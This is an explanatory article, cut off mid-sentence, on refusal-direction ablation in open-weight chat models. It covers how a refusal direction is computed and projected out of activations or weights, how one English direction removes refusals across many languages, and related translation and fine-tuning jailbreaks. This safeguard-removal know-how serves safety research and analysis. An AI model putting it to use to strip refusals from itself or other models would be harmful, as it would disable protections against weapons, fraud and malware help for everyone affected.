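# Removing refusal in every language at once: refusal-direction ablation and the safety of open-weight models

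## How refusal works inside a model and how it can be removed

Refusal-direction ablation stops a chat model from refusing harmful requests by editing its internal numbers, without retraining it. A chat model is a large language model (a neural network that writes text piece by piece) that its developer has trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Most chat models decline to help with weapons, fraud or malicious software. In 2024, researchers showed that in many of them this behaviour depends heavily on one direction in the model's internal state, and that removing that direction stops most refusals. Because the edit requires access to the model's internals, it is mainly a problem for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and change. Practitioners call the permanent form of the edit "abliteration", a blend of "ablation"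 and "obliteration".

### What safety training changes

Developers build a chat model in stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text, and it picks up whatever that text contains, including harmful knowledge. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples to shape how it answers. This stage includes safety training, in which developers may show the model harmful requests paired with refusals. Or they may use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model produces several answers and developers reward the kind that human raters prefer. Safety training adjusts the model's parameters until it is likely to refuse harmful requests and still likely to answer harmless ones helpfully.

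Training a model to refuse seems to leave most of the underlying knowledge in place. In one of the studies reviewed in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), preference optimisation, a common alternative to reinforcement learning, left a model's capacity for toxic text intact, and the model learned to bypass it. This suggests that an attacker only has to remove the refusal to reach the knowledge.

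A model's weights are numbers that stay fixed after training and are the same for every prompt, while its activations are numbers it computes afresh each time it processes text. The model turns every token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the list and adds the result to it. The list at a given layer and position in the text is an activation. It is a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, typically thousands. Researchers have found that models often represent a concept as a direction in this space, and the more strongly the concept is present, the further the activation lies along that direction.

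### Computing the direction and taking it out

To find the refusal direction, r, researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at the same place each time, and average the activations for each set. They then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, which gives a vector pointing from the harmless average to the harmful one, and scale that vector to length one.

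Any two prompts differ in topic, wording and length, but averaging over many prompts cancels most of those differences and leaves whatever consistently separates the groups. This can include differences unrelated to refusal. If the harmful prompts were all about computers, for example, the direction would partly encode computers. Young lists this kind of contamination among the reasons an edit may fail on a particular model. A difference of averages is also only a correlation, so researchers compute candidate directions at many places in the network and keep the one whose removal lowers refusal the most. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure before applying it to other languages.

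Ablation removes an activation's component along r:

x' = x − r(r·x)

Here x is the original activation and x' is the edited one. The dot product r·x (the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries) measures how far x extends along r. Multiplying r by this number gives the part of x that lies along the refusal direction, which the formula subtracts from x.

A model whose activations had only two entries would make the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose the harmful prompts average (4, 5) and the harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). Now a new harmful prompt produces the activation x = (5, 5):

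- r·x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7
- r(r·x) = (4.2, 5.6)
- x' = (5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

The edited activation has no component along r, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0. The same formula turns both the harmful average (4, 5) and the harmless average (1, 1) into (0.16, −0.12). The averages become identical because they differed only along r. Later layers that relied on this difference to trigger a refusal can no longer use it.

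Ablation also shifts harmless prompts, which can cause side effects. In the toy case, the harmless average had a component of 1.4 along r before the edit and has none afterwards. This example exaggerates the damage because it removes one of only two dimensions, whereas a real model has several thousand. Young surveys several later variants of the method that are meant mainly to limit these side effects.

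The opposite operation is to add a multiple of r to the activations, which pushes any prompt towards the harmful side.

### The 2024 experiments

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a single refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Ablating that direction prevented the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones.

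The same vector also makes the model refuse harmless requests, which suggests that it carries the refusal signal itself. Ablation alone would not have shown this, because it might have stopped refusals by damaging the model more generally, and a badly damaged model doesn't refuse reliably either. A later control supports this interpretation. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) ablated a random direction perpendicular to the refusal direction, and refusal did not change.

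Arditi and colleagues found that the edited models scored close to the originals on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, with the consistent exception of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Their paper's phrase "minimal effect on other capabilities" is accurate for most tests but understates this drop. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, saw the same drop in newer models. Ablating the difference-of-averages direction lowered TruthfulQA scores from 61.1 to 52.8 for Gemma 2 9B, from 70.8 to 63.3 for Qwen 2.5 14B, and from 52.8 to 48.7 for Llama 3 8B. This may be because some of the test's questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models learn to refuse.

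The result came only from English prompts and open models up to a certain size. The method for choosing the best candidate direction was also a heuristic, so a failed edit might only mean that the heuristic chose a poor direction.

Model size has not been much of a barrier to removing refusal. Shi and colleagues applied the method to a 320-billion-parameter model with a considerably different architecture and cut refusal by 41 to 89 percentage points across seven sets of harmful prompts, although some refusals, concentrated in a few kinds of content, survived every edit they tried. Newer models are not consistently more resistant either. Young compared an older and a newer release in five pairs of open models. After direction-based edits, the newer release retained between 1 percentage point less refusal and 37 points more than the older one, depending on the pair and the method.

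### From a temporary edit to a permanent one

The ablation described so far changes the model's activations on every prompt. Arditi and colleagues also gave an equivalent method that edits the weights once, beforehand. An activation is a running total of contributions from many parts of the network, so if no contribution has a component along r, the total doesn't either. The edit applies the same projection as in the formula to the weights of every part that adds to the total.

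The result is an ordinary model file that runs in the same software and at the same speed as the original. Once one person has made the edit, thousands of others can download and use the model without knowing how the method works.

The edit also requires only prompts and the hardware to run the model on them. There is no need to retrain the model or collect harmful answers for it to imitate.

### Why public weights make the difference

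With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and users send text back and forth. They can try to talk the model out of refusing, but they can't reach its activations. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which deals with measuring what open models can do once their safeguards are gone, accordingly treats the modification of weights and internal states as a threat to open-weight models alone. (A thief who copied a hosted model's weights would of course have the same powers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025.)

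A hosted model also has protections beyond its own refusals. The developer can filter its inputs and outputs, monitor for abuse and close accounts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a developer can release such filters alongside an open model, but anyone running the model can switch them off. The trained refusal that ablation targets is therefore often the last safeguard left on an open-weight model.

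Hosted and open-weight models differ just as much in what a developer can do after a mistake. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. A platform can delete a model's files, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real obstacle for casual misusers, but this does not remove copies on private disks. A developer who releases a corrected version cannot make anyone adopt it. Since the model runs on other people's computers, the developer also cannot see how people use it (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026) or trace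 a particular misuse to its source.

Open weights also have benefits, so none of this settles whether developers should release them. Researchers can examine a model without asking permission, users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and people can adapt models to languages that the large companies neglect. The 2024 finding also depended on open weights, since outsiders could not have computed a refusal direction for a model they could reach only through a chat window.

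### Fine-tuning and translation

Ablation is one of several ways around a refusal, and it is easy to confuse with two others.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changes the weights, but it does so by training the model further on harmful requests paired with compliant answers until it mostly stops refusing. Shi and colleagues cite one study that used about a hundred examples and an hour on one graphics processor, and another that spent less than $200 to bring a 70-billion-parameter chat model's refusal rate down to roughly one percent. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service on their hosted models, which exposes those models too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an attack of this kind that used ten examples and cost under $0.20, and concludes that restricting open weights misses the more basic weakness. That is a fair point about fine-tuning, but it doesn't apply to ablation,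 because a fine-tuning service accepts examples and gives no access to activations or weights. For the same reason that the two attacks differ, a safeguard built to withstand further training may not withstand ablation.

Translating harmful requests into other languages can bypass refusal without changing the model. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful English instructions into twelve languages with a public translation service, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 1% of the instructions in English and 53% in Zulu. For 79% of the instructions, at least one of four low-resource languages (languages with little text and few tools available for training models) produced a harmful answer. The attack exploits weak safety training in some languages, so it works on hosted models, and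 developers can respond by improving that training. Its success also depends on how the instructions are translated. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) replaced machine translation with human translators, and the success rate rose by about 12% in isiXhosa and more than quadrupled in isiZulu.

Ablation, by contrast, removes refusals the model learned in training. It should therefore have the most effect in languages where the model is well protected, and little effect where the model hardly refuses to begin with.

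### Not refusing and giving a harmful answer

The Yong study also shows why the rate of refusals and the rate of harmful answers, which are often confused, need separate names. Its annotators sorted GPT-4's replies into refusals, harmful answers that engaged with the request, and unclear replies, such as nonsense or text that only translated the prompt.

| Language | Refused | Unclear | Harmful answer |
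|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Zulu | 17.1% | 29.8% | 53.1% |
| Scots Gaelic | 45.2% | 11.7% | 43.1% |
| Hmong | 4.6% | 66.5% | 28.9% |
| Guarani | 18.3% | 65.8% | 16.0% |

The compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse. The attack success rate is the share that received an answer judged harmful. Hmong has the highest compliance rate in the table, at 95%, and Scots Gaelic has the lowest of the low-resource languages, at 55%. Scots Gaelic nevertheless has a higher attack success rate than Hmong, in which two thirds of the model's replies were of no evident use.

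English has the same gap. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automatic judges against human labels. One of its two sets of answers contained 330 replies by GPT-4o mini to disguised harmful requests. None of the replies was a refusal, but human labelers counted only 73 as successful attacks. The judges had trouble with this set, and more than a third of the answers that one widely used judge marked as successes were failures according to the human labels, which inflates the attack success rate. Replies may also open with a refusal and then supply part of what the user wanted, so the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats refusal as an intermediate signal and bases its verdict on what the answer contains.

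Arditi and colleagues scored answers separately for refusal and safety. Much of the later work reports only compliance, and the reliability of that number depends on the judge. Young cites a comparison of judges with human labels, scored from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. Searching for stock refusal phrases scored 0.37, and fine-tuned language-model judges scored about 0.81. WildGuard, the classifier that Wang and colleagues used across languages, scored 0.61, which is usable but far from exact. A high compliance rate after ablation shows that the refusals are gone, but how much the model can actually help still depends on its abilities, which ablation does not increase.

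### Reach and fragility

English was the natural place to start because most safety training and test prompts are in English, but results in English don't show whether the edit also works in other languages. A model might have learned to refuse separately in each language, in which case removing refusal in English would leave it largely intact in the others, and an attacker would need prompts and a new direction for every language. It might instead have learned one refusal signal that all its languages share. Wang and colleagues found that a direction computed from English prompts also removes refusals in many other languages. How many languages one such direction affects, and how completely, must be measured, and the answer matters to every developer who tests a model's safety in English and releases it worldwide.

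The other open question is whether safety that can be removed this way is fragile by nature or only as developers now train it. It may be fragile by nature, because a model that keeps its harmful knowledge and learns to withhold it must somewhere compute the decision to withhold, and anyone with the weights can look for that computation and disable it. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make tampering laborious. But a network need not represent so much of the decision along a single direction in its activations. Wollschläger and colleagues have already found several directions that control refusal, and a different training method might spread refusal across more of them, or teach the model to refuse even when the usual direction is missing. If that works, the 2024 edit was easy partly because of how developers trained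 those 13 models.

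## One English direction tested in fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues framed two hypotheses about whether a refusal direction computed from one language would work in others. The weaker, which they call English-centric, is that a direction computed from English prompts also controls refusal in other languages. Earlier studies gave some reason to expect this, having found that models trained mostly on English text often use English as a hidden intermediate step when working in another language. The stronger hypothesis, universality, is that a direction computed from any language the model handles well would work about as well as any other, with English having no special position.

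An English direction that works in Korean would fit both hypotheses. Telling them apart also requires computing directions from other languages and testing those. Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of direction in work they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

### The prompts, the models and the judge

The team took the English prompts that Arditi and colleagues had used, which combine harmful requests from public test collections with ordinary instructions. They used Google Translate to translate them into thirteen languages: German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. The resulting dataset, PolyRefuse, covers seven writing systems and has 572 harmful test prompts in each language.

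Every language has the same requests, so differences in refusal rates can't come from milder requests in some languages, but they could come from bad translation. To check for this, the team translated the prompts back into English and scored how closely their meaning matched the originals, with 100 as a perfect match. Dutch scored 91.4, Thai 81.6 and Yoruba 72.4, which might suggest that some Yoruba prompts had lost their meaning. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, later extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and ran the same kind of check. Their harmful Yoruba prompts scored 91.8, between Thai and Korean. The evidence that translation spoiled the Yoruba results is therefore mixed.

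Wang and colleagues tested open chat models from four families: Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi. They computed candidate directions from prompts outside the test set and discarded those whose removal disturbed the model's other behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the chosen English direction cut refusal of harmful English prompts from 99% to 2%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 68.5 to 68.0. Removing a difference of averages taken from elsewhere in the same network left refusal at 100%, so the effect depends on which vector is removed.

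The team translated the replies into English and used the WildGuard classifier to label each one as a refusal or compliance. This allowed them to use one classifier for all fourteen languages, but it added a second round of machine translation, after which a clumsy refusal might no longer read as a refusal.

### Compliance before the edit

Before removing anything, the team measured how often three of the models complied with the harmful prompts. The figures are percentages.

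| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Italian | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
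| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Yoruba is an outlier in every model. Llama also refuses much less often in Korean and Japanese than in English, even though both languages have plenty of training text, so scarce data can't fully explain weak refusal.

Wang and colleagues use the term "safety-aligned language" fairly loosely. They flagged compliance above 10%, and ten of the fourteen languages exceed that level in Qwen. The ten include German, Chinese and Thai, which the team later used as examples of safety-aligned languages. In effect, the term covers every language in the set except Yoruba.

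The rates also depend on the judge. Aziz and colleagues ran the same three models on the PolyRefuse test prompts with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They found that Llama failed to refuse 49.5% of the Korean prompts, compared with 29.2% in Wang and colleagues' results, and that Gemma failed to refuse 33.4% of the Yoruba prompts, compared with 56.6%. The two teams may also have generated the replies differently, so a gap of ten or twenty points between two languages is much less certain than the gap between 2% and 90% in the ablation experiments.

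### Removing the English direction

When Wang and colleagues ablated the English direction, compliance with harmful requests rose steeply in all the safety-aligned languages and in every model tested, including Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B, which had previously refused well across languages. The direction came from English text alone, but ablating it also removed refusals in languages with other scripts, such as Arabic, Thai and Korean.

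In Yoruba, Gemma's compliance rose from 57% to 87%. This increase is smaller than those in other languages partly because Gemma had fewer Yoruba refusals to lose. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) therefore uses a fairer measure, the share of the original refusals that the edit eliminated. Gemma refused 43% of the Yoruba prompts before the edit and 13% after it, so the edit eliminated about 70% of the refusals. In a language where compliance rose from 3% to 95%, that share would be about 95%. The English direction does act on Yoruba, but less completely than on the other languages.

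Ivanova repeated the English part of the experiment on Qwen 2.5 14B, and removing the direction raised compliance from 4.9% to 99.8%. She works in the same Munich research group as several members of the original team and used a modified copy of their code, so this confirms that the result is repeatable but is not a fully independent test.

### Directions from German, Chinese and Thai

To test the stronger hypothesis, Wang and colleagues computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and removed each in turn from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They found that English had no advantage as a source. Removing any of the three directions raised compliance to nearly 90% or more in every safety-aligned language. In Gemma, it also raised Yoruba compliance above 90%, slightly higher than removing the English direction had.

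Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian transferred similarly. Directions from Yoruba transferred poorly, though somewhat better in Gemma, which refuses more in Yoruba than the other two models do. The Yoruba result rules out universality across all languages, which is why the paper's title restricts the claim to safety-aligned languages.

The result is still substantial when limited to safety-aligned languages. None of those Wang and colleagues tested kept most of its refusals after they removed another language's refusal direction.

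Aziz and colleagues also computed a refusal direction from ten high-resource languages pooled together and compared it with the English direction. Removing the pooled direction lowered refusal more than removing the English one in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and by a similar amount in Llama 3.1 8B. Pooling probably helps because it averages out features specific to English prompts. If so, the English direction is a good estimate of a signal the languages share, but not the best one available.

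### Adding a direction to restore refusal

Wang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, adding the English, German and Thai refusal directions to the activations of unmodified models. Compliance with harmful prompts fell to zero or near zero in most languages. In Gemma, the English direction reduced compliance to 0% in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba, where compliance stayed higher than in the other languages whichever of the three directions was added.

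Their explanation is that refusal is hard to induce or remove in a language "where the concept of safety alignment does not exist". That seems too strong for Gemma. Adding the English direction halved its compliance in Yoruba, and removing the direction eliminated most of its Yoruba refusals. Neither would happen if the model had no such concept in Yoruba. The amount added may have been too small. When Aziz and colleagues added increasing amounts of their pooled direction, refusal peaked at larger amounts in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and even then some prompts were not refused.

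The addition experiment measured refusals only on harmful prompts. Arditi and colleagues had already found that adding the direction makes a model refuse harmless requests too. The recovered refusals therefore show that adding the direction increases refusal, as removing it reduces refusal, but they don't amount to a usable safeguard.

### Why one direction might serve many languages

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the similarity of refusal directions across languages. For pairs of languages, they measured the cosine similarity between one language's refusal direction and the difference between the other's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The similarity was consistently high at the place in the network where they had extracted the direction. If all the directions point roughly the same way, subtracting the English one also subtracts most of the others.

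They present the similarities as heatmaps, without numerical values. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, give values for the corresponding directions in Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and the major Indian languages. In the middle of the network, the cosine similarity was about 0.90 between English and the five Indian languages they tested, and about 0.95 among the Indian languages.

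How much does removing one direction take from another? Let r be the English direction and s the direction for a second language, both of length one, with cosine c between them, so that r·s = c. Applying the ablation formula to s gives

s' = s − r(r·s) = s − cr

and the squared length of what remains is

s'·s' = s·s − 2c(r·s) + c²(r·r) = 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c²

Removing the first direction therefore leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the second direction's length. For example, in two dimensions, if r is (1, 0) and s is (0.9, 0.44), removing r from s leaves (0, 0.44).

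| Cosine with the removed direction | Fraction of length left |
|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 1.00 |

When the English direction and the second language's direction have a cosine of 0.9, the edit leaves the harmful and harmless averages in the second language 44% as far apart as before. The cosine must reach 0.995 for that distance to fall to a tenth of its original size, and at 0.37 the distance barely changes. Rough parallelism is therefore not enough to explain why refusal disappeared almost entirely.

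Ablating r would suppress refusals in every language if the later layers responded only to the shared part. They would trigger a refusal when an activation extends far enough along r and be unaffected by anything perpendicular to it. Ablation would then set the quantity they rely on to zero, whatever the cosine. The remaining 44% would be information that plays no part in refusing, such as the wording or topics that distinguish the two sets of prompts in that language.

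On this simplified picture, the cosine matters more for how well a language was protected before ablation. If the harmful and harmless averages in the second language lie a distance d apart, they differ along r by only cd. In Sarvam-30B the distance was 37.4 in English and between 22 and 25 in the Indian languages. With c at 0.9, the difference along r in the Indian languages is about 20 to 22.5, or 53 to 60% of the English value. A model that refuses only when the shift along r reaches a fixed threshold would then refuse less often in Hindi than in English, and removing r would remove the refusals in both languages.

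Kompella and Mahajan found, however, that the direction they measured, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, was nearly perpendicular (a cosine of at most 0.10) to the change in activations that accompanied an actual refusal. That change arose late in the network and built up as the model wrote its reply. The harm direction still had a causal effect on refusal. Adding it at every step made the model refuse 65% of the harmful Indian-language prompts it had otherwise answered. Languages may therefore share a mechanism for detecting harm without sharing all of the mechanism that turns detection into refusal. The late build-up may be particular to models that write out their reasoning before answering, as Sarvam-30B does and the models in the PolyRefuse experiments do not.

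The languages may share less at a finer grain. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) examined the same Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in eight languages using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation down into a small number of active components. In Llama and Qwen, the components tied to harmful or safe answers overlapped in direction with those that encode the prompt's language, especially late in the network. In Gemma, the two sets were largely separate. English consistently shared safety components the least with the other languages, which is odd if it also supplies a direction that works in all of them. Both findings could hold if the direction is a coarse average over many components that differ somewhat between languages. In that case, "language-agnostic" describes the edit's effect better than it describes the model's internals.

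### How the prompts affect the similarity

Before computing a direction, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful prompts that the model seemed ready to answer, judging by the probability that its reply would begin with a typical refusal word in that language. This was a sensible step, meant to make the remaining activations reflect refusal.

The filter does change what the similarity means. In a language with weak refusal, it keeps only the prompts that the model handles much as it handles English ones. Directions computed from those prompts are likely to be more alike than directions computed from all the harmful prompts. High similarity therefore means that the model's refusals resemble one another across languages, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model when it fails to refuse. The compliance rates don't have this problem, since the test set kept all 572 prompts in every language.

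Parallel translation can also raise the similarity. The harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic as well as harmfulness, and the topic difference is the same in every language because the requests are the same. The directions may be similar partly because the harmful prompts in every language concern, say, crime and computers. Sampling error lowers the similarity, since two noisy estimates of the same direction will never have a cosine of exactly 1. It isn't clear which effect is larger. The ablation results are stronger evidence for a shared signal than the similarity is, because they measure what the model does.

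### Weaker separation outside English

Models comply with harmful prompts more often in some languages than in others, which a shared refusal direction can't explain. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In English, the activations of the two kinds of prompt form distinct groups, while in other languages the groups lie closer together or overlap. A harmful prompt in Thai may then fall between the groups, where the model doesn't reliably refuse.

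They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each activation's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean the groups overlap.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
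| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English has the highest score in every model, as the account predicts, but Yoruba does not fit. In Llama and Qwen it scores higher than German, although Llama complied with 83% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Of the three models, Gemma has the lowest Yoruba score but refuses most often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba activations bunch tightly together, which raises the score even though the two groups are close. If so, the score is a poor measure of the gap their explanation depends on. In the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, Ivanova got the expected order, with scores of 0.36 for English and 0.09 for Yoruba.

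The harmful prompts that the models answered also support the account. In plots of the activations, they lay between the refused prompts and the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues subtracted the average activation of the refused prompts from that of the answered ones, then added the resulting vector to the activations of refused prompts in six languages. This made Qwen and Gemma answer between 20% and 38% of them and Llama between 21% and 100%. Subtracting the same vector from the activations of answered prompts made the models refuse at least three quarters of them in every case. Some of these averages must rest on very few examples, since Gemma answered only eight of the 572 German test prompts (1.4%).

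Aziz and colleagues dispute the idea that models fail in low-resource languages because they represent harm too weakly there. They scored each prompt by how far its activation extended along the direction from the ten high-resource languages. In most of the 23 languages, including several in which the model seldom refused, a random harmful prompt outscored a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, where chance would be 50%. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model refuses.

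Both teams could be right about what they measured. The silhouette score uses distances in the whole activation space, where thousands of irrelevant dimensions can blur two groups that are well ordered along one line. But the two accounts imply different repairs. If a model barely distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in a language, it needs to learn the difference. If it distinguishes them but the signal is too weak to trigger refusal, lowering the threshold may be enough. The results of Aziz and colleagues favour the second explanation for many, but by no means all, of the failures they studied.

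On either account, English data can be enough to remove refusal from another language but not enough to install it. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used only English examples to train models to refuse, and found that this did not ensure safety in other European languages, even for the same kinds of harm. An attacker only has to delete a signal that several languages depend on, while a developer has to make sure that harmful prompts in each language trigger it.

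### From fourteen languages to every language

Wang and colleagues write that the transfer appears independent of a language's grammar, script and resource level. Their data support this better for grammar and script than for resource level. The fourteen languages include unrelated ones with very different writing systems, but eight are related European languages, and Ivanova argues that only Yoruba is unambiguously low-resource. Every intervention also behaved differently in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues warn that the findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

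The English direction worked in all twelve tested languages other than English and Yoruba, but a sample this small could miss exceptions. If one in five safety-aligned languages were an exception, a random sample of twelve would still include none of them about 7% of the time (0.8 to the twelfth power). The sample was also not random, since seven of the twelve languages belong to the same family as English. The evidence fairly supports the claim that the direction works in most languages in which these models refuse reliably, but extending that claim to every language is an extrapolation.

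Studies of low-resource languages have found refusal directions that are much less parallel to the English one. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compared English with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using prompts corrected by native speakers. In Mistral and Qwen 2.5, all cosines with the English direction were between −0.15 and 0.14. In Llama, Swahili reached 0.46, while the other three were again close to zero. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to PolyRefuse and found a direction parallel to the English one in Belarusian, but not in Bashkir, Tajik or Yoruba.

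Low cosines do not show whether the English edit would work in those languages. Oppong and colleagues measured the geometry without removing anything, and their main figures come from a single depth in each network, so they could miss a similarity at other depths. By the calculation above, a cosine of 0.46 leaves 89% of the Swahili direction in place, but the edit could still remove whatever Swahili refusals there are if later layers rely on the part shared with English. Only an ablation experiment can test this, and the 70% reduction in Gemma's Yoruba refusals is a reason not to assume the edit would fail.

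### Limits of the models and the measure

All the harmful requests began as English test prompts, so the experiments barely test harms that people describe in local slang or that matter in only one country. This may make little difference to the geometry, however. Oppong and colleagues had native speakers rewrite the literal translations in terms natural to their own communities, and the directions from the two versions had cosine similarities of 0.95 or higher.

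The three models with the most detailed results date from 2024 and have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Some newer open models refuse far more evenly across languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) lists attack success rates below 3% for gpt-oss and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts translated into Amharic. When a model refuses more reliably in more languages, ablation has more refusal to remove, but the 2025 results can't show whether ablating a single English direction would remove it.

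Wang and colleagues ablated the direction while the models ran. The equivalent weight edit should give the same results, but people who publish ablated models often use variants that change only parts of the network or limit the edit's strength. Those models could still refuse more often in some languages than the tested models did.

The most important limit is that the team counted non-refusals without checking whether the answers were useful. They point to a Korean example in which the ablated Gemma accepted a request for demeaning material and then wrote something supportive, which counted as compliance. They say such cases are a fairly small fraction of the total, but the fraction could be much larger for languages that a model handles badly. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that attacks using low-resource languages succeeded 96.0% of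 the time when any answer without stock refusal phrases counted as a success, and 2.7% of the time when a judge scored how specific and convincing the answers were.

As compliance rises, the model also seems to give more harmful answers in languages it handles reasonably well. When Ivanova removed the English direction, the attack success rate in Belarusian rose from 16% to 91%.

### What an attacker no longer needs

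Because the English direction works in other languages, an attacker doesn't need prompts or a new direction for each additional language. This saves little money, since anyone could translate the prompts with a public service, as Wang and colleagues did for their whole dataset.

Being able to reuse an English direction matters more in languages where translating the prompts would not have been enough. Computing a refusal direction requires examples of the model refusing, and these are scarce in a language like Yoruba. The directions that Wang and colleagues computed from Yoruba worked badly in most other languages, while one computed from English eliminated most of Gemma's Yoruba refusals.

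The transfer also means that a person can weaken refusals in other languages without intending to. Someone who edits a model with English prompts, for English-speaking users, also weakens its refusals in Korean, Arabic and Thai, even if they can't read those languages. To find out how the edited model behaves in Thai, however, an attacker still needs Thai prompts and some way to read the replies.

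## Languages in which the model already refuses little

In many low-resource languages, an unmodified chat model answers most harmful requests. Ablation can't raise compliance much in those languages, so it can look ineffective even when it removes nearly all the remaining refusals. Wang and colleagues tested only one such language, Yoruba, and couldn't tell whether its unusual results were specific to Yoruba or typical of such languages.

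### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to PolyRefuse, the set of translated prompts, and repeated the experiments on Qwen 2.5 14B. Belarusian is closely related to Russian. Bashkir is a Turkic language from the Russian republic of Bashkortostan, and Tajik is closely related to Farsi but uses the Cyrillic alphabet. On a scale from 0 to 5 for the data and tools available in a language, Belarusian and Thai score 3, Yoruba scores 2, and Bashkir and Tajik score 1. Ivanova translated the prompts by machine. She is not a native speaker of any of the three added languages, so she checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. She trusts her check of the Bashkir prompts least.

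Before any edit, the model complied with 4.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Removing the English direction raised compliance to 99.8% in Belarusian, 97.7% in Bashkir and 99.1% in Tajik. The gain was 75 percentage points in Belarusian but only 10 in Bashkir and 7 in Tajik. These small gains can make the English direction seem ineffective in Bashkir and Tajik, where the model already complied with most prompts.

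### Correcting for the ceiling

The comparison is misleading because a language that starts at 92% has only 8 points left to gain. Ivanova's measure, the share of the original refusals that the edit removed, corrects for this:

Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

The denominator, or headroom, is the share of prompts that the model refused before the edit. A Δ of 1 means that the edit removed every refusal, and 0 means that it had no net effect. For Belarusian,

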